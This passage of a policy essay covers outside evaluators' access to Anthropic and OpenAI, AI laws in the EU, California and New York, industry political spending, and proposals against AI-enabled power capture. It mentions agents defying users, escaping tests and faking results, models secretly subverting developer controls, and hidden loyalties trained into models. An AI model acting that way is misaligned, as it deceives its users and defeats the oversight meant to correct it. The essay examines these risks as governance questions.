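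METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with developers, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledged that this had affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating the text, but it stood by its conclusions.

### What changed afterwards

The investigation gave the public a much better account of the attack than OpenAI's report alone could have. Its other effects are less clear. OpenAI had already tightened its controls and paused some training before METR published, and the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed in July, would probably have forced some response anyway.

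METR used the attention to ask for a regular system in which independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It had documented 44 cases of agents defying users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to make other employees more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

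California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can compel OpenAI to hand over documents and answer questions, which METR could not do.

### Have the companies kept their promise?

On 12 September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. The arrangements they later announced were quite different:

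| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; others have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and staff for each assessment, but no access to Slack, where employees message each other |
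| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Particular questions about whether models misbehave and whether tests would detect it |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow removals that METR may dispute publicly | Rules differ; OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels still need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has carried out much of its pledge with METR, but nobody can judge the result until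 METR reports something the company would rather hide.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower subject than it had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checks were the main purpose of the original pledge.

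Employees will also find it difficult to raise concerns. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. So far, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. It told the broadcaster that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

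### Testing by permission

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even full access would not be enough, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have a legal right to be there and can order a bank to change what it does.

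Outsiders with limited access have found out important things, and METR disclosed its own social ties, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. The stronger point is that if a company chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back, a strict evaluator risks losing its work to a lenient one, even if nobody behaves dishonestly. The companies can also offer evaluators a great deal of money. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it one of the four assessors, and Goodfire declined.

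Evaluators do not need permission to test open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models that the companies took no part in. But outsiders cannot test a model without permission if its developer has not released it, and they should worry most about exclusive access to such a model.

Legal powers could solve much of this. A regulator could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all developers and give them a right of entry. The developer would then gain nothing by preferring a lenient evaluator, and an honest evaluator would not lose access for publishing bad news.

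### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards such powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. American laws mostly require companies to publish and report:

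| | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
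| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None, because it is voluntary |

The maximum European fine for OpenAI, whose revenue is running at $50 billion a year, would be about $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026, so the American state laws rely mainly on publicity and the threat of further lawsuits.

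Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump. It has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it as a reason for its assessments, but nobody can take a company to court for breaking it. In May 2026, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* noted that no federal framework covered what happened inside the laboratories, and the accord did not create a binding one.

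### Accidents, misuse or capture?

These measures mainly address accidents and misuse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. If an AI helped its owner seize power under the owner's close supervision, that might not count. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

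The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Its code of practice concentrates on weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could include deceiving voters on a ruler's behalf, but the Act exempts military and national security uses. It also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a developer may be able to keep its strongest model outside the Act by using it only for its own research.

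SB 53's summaries of internal risks come closer to addressing capture, because they could reveal that a company has an unreleased model far ahead of the rest. Its whistleblower rules could also help by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But an engineer whose manager asked her to train a secret loyalty into a model might not qualify, since managing safety risks might not be her job and the request might not fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

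Since August 2026, European whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. American law also protects employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic's, who report fraud against shareholders. But shareholders could profit greatly from a seizure of power, so a law against defrauding them does little to protect everyone else from one.

### Money and elections

Owners can help or harm the politicians who vote on laws the owners dislike. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. Meta set aside a reported $65 million for state elections in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.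 Public First hoped to raise about $50 million in all for that year's elections.

These figures are not final spending totals for the run-up to the November 2026 elections, and some groups counted promises as well as money received. Even so, the $190 million on one side was almost ten times Anthropic's gift and nearly four times Public First's target. It would have paid for only about four days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, so the companies could afford far more.

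The best-known donor on the side of regulation was Anthropic, itself a frontier developer. It may sincerely want stricter laws, but it is unlikely to pay for a campaign to break up frontier developers. American charities, which include many safety organisations, are legally barred from supporting or opposing candidates. They can lobby within limits, but they face companies that lobby on a much larger scale. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, roughly half of what 80,000 Hours estimated was spent worldwide in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI.

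Political spending can deter legislators without changing many votes. The super PAC Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other legislators could see that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too. But wealthy companies do not always get what they want. Several large technology companies had wanted a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered his Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

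### Remedies aimed at capture

Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable AI with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislature, a court or an opposition party could then check a government's claims with AI as good as the government's own. SB 53 takes a modest step in this direction with a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which would help universities and small companies but would not give them a frontier developer's unreleased models. Wider access also brings the risk of leaks, as it reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview.

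Another proposal is for governments to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier's AI has an independent 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. An army that buys from only one supplier has a 10% chance that all its AI is compromised. If it buys equally from three, the chance that most of its AI is compromised falls to 2.8%, though the chance that some of it is rises to 27%. The benefit would be much smaller if the three suppliers had trained their models on each other's outputs or hired the same contractor.

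Buying from several suppliers makes a government less dependent on any one company, but it can also make a company's ethical objections easier to ignore. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons partly because he had other suppliers who raised none. Having several suppliers therefore needs to be combined with a law that limits what the government may ask any of them to do.

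Auditors could look for secret loyalties directly. Apollo's work at OpenAI is useful preparation, because it involves checking whether a model might secretly subvert its developer's controls and whether anyone would notice. But an auditor checking whether an AI follows its developer's intentions could approve an AI that the chief executive had made loyal to himself. To detect this kind of capture, auditors have to test whose orders the AI follows when those orders conflict with the law, and inspect the training data and the version that insiders use. Nobody has shown that such an audit can reliably find a well-hidden loyalty.

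Some people want a single national or international project to build superintelligent AI because it would end the race between developers, but it would also remove the rivals that now keep each other in check. Requiring several branches of government to approve changes to the AI's instructions could reduce this danger, as could keeping the people who train it separate from those who command the army. These limits are easiest to impose before the project has a powerful AI, because afterwards the people they restrain may be strong enough to ignore them.

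### A ban on superintelligence

A ban on building superintelligence would prevent anyone from taking control of one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The requirement for public support addresses the political risk as well as the technical one.

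Hibbard thought prohibition impossible because ordinary people would eventually be able to build AI in secret. For now, his own first premise makes a ban easier, because the strongest models need huge data centres and a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so governments know where to look. As methods improve, a ban becomes harder to enforce because inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller projects. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of 4 each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in three years.

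A ban would probably also have to take effect well before superintelligence, because an AI that could automate research might make the remaining progress by itself. Even then, a ban with a high threshold might allow AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as hacking and strategy, the capability required in Forethought's coup scenarios.

### Can a government be trusted with the remedy?

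The people who warn about AI may also benefit from the response. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the greatest danger has historically come from people using technology to gather wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who warned of extinction were the people best placed to use AI this way. A licensing system could help them by imposing costs that only the largest companies can afford. Nationalisation would concentrate power further by giving one government control of both the AI and the army. A ban would need inspectors with wide powers, and an official who controlled the inspectors could exempt his own project.

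Part of the reply is that power would not stay widely spread if governments did nothing. Five developers already dominate frontier AI development, and a president can use existing laws to threaten a company, as happened to Anthropic. Without new rules, the government could still obtain AI for surveillance, and citizens would have fewer ways to object.

A government can also regulate AI developers without owning them or giving an official control of any AI. A law can require developers to publish whose orders their models obey, protect employees who reveal a model's secret loyalty, and let outsiders test unreleased models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reduce the burden on small companies by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The risk of abuse is much greater when one official can decide which projects may continue, so that power needs review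 by courts and a legislature that the official does not control.

Hibbard relied on voters to keep the regulator honest. Voters can do that only if the rules also cover the government's own AI, but the exemptions for national security and lawful federal activity largely exclude it.
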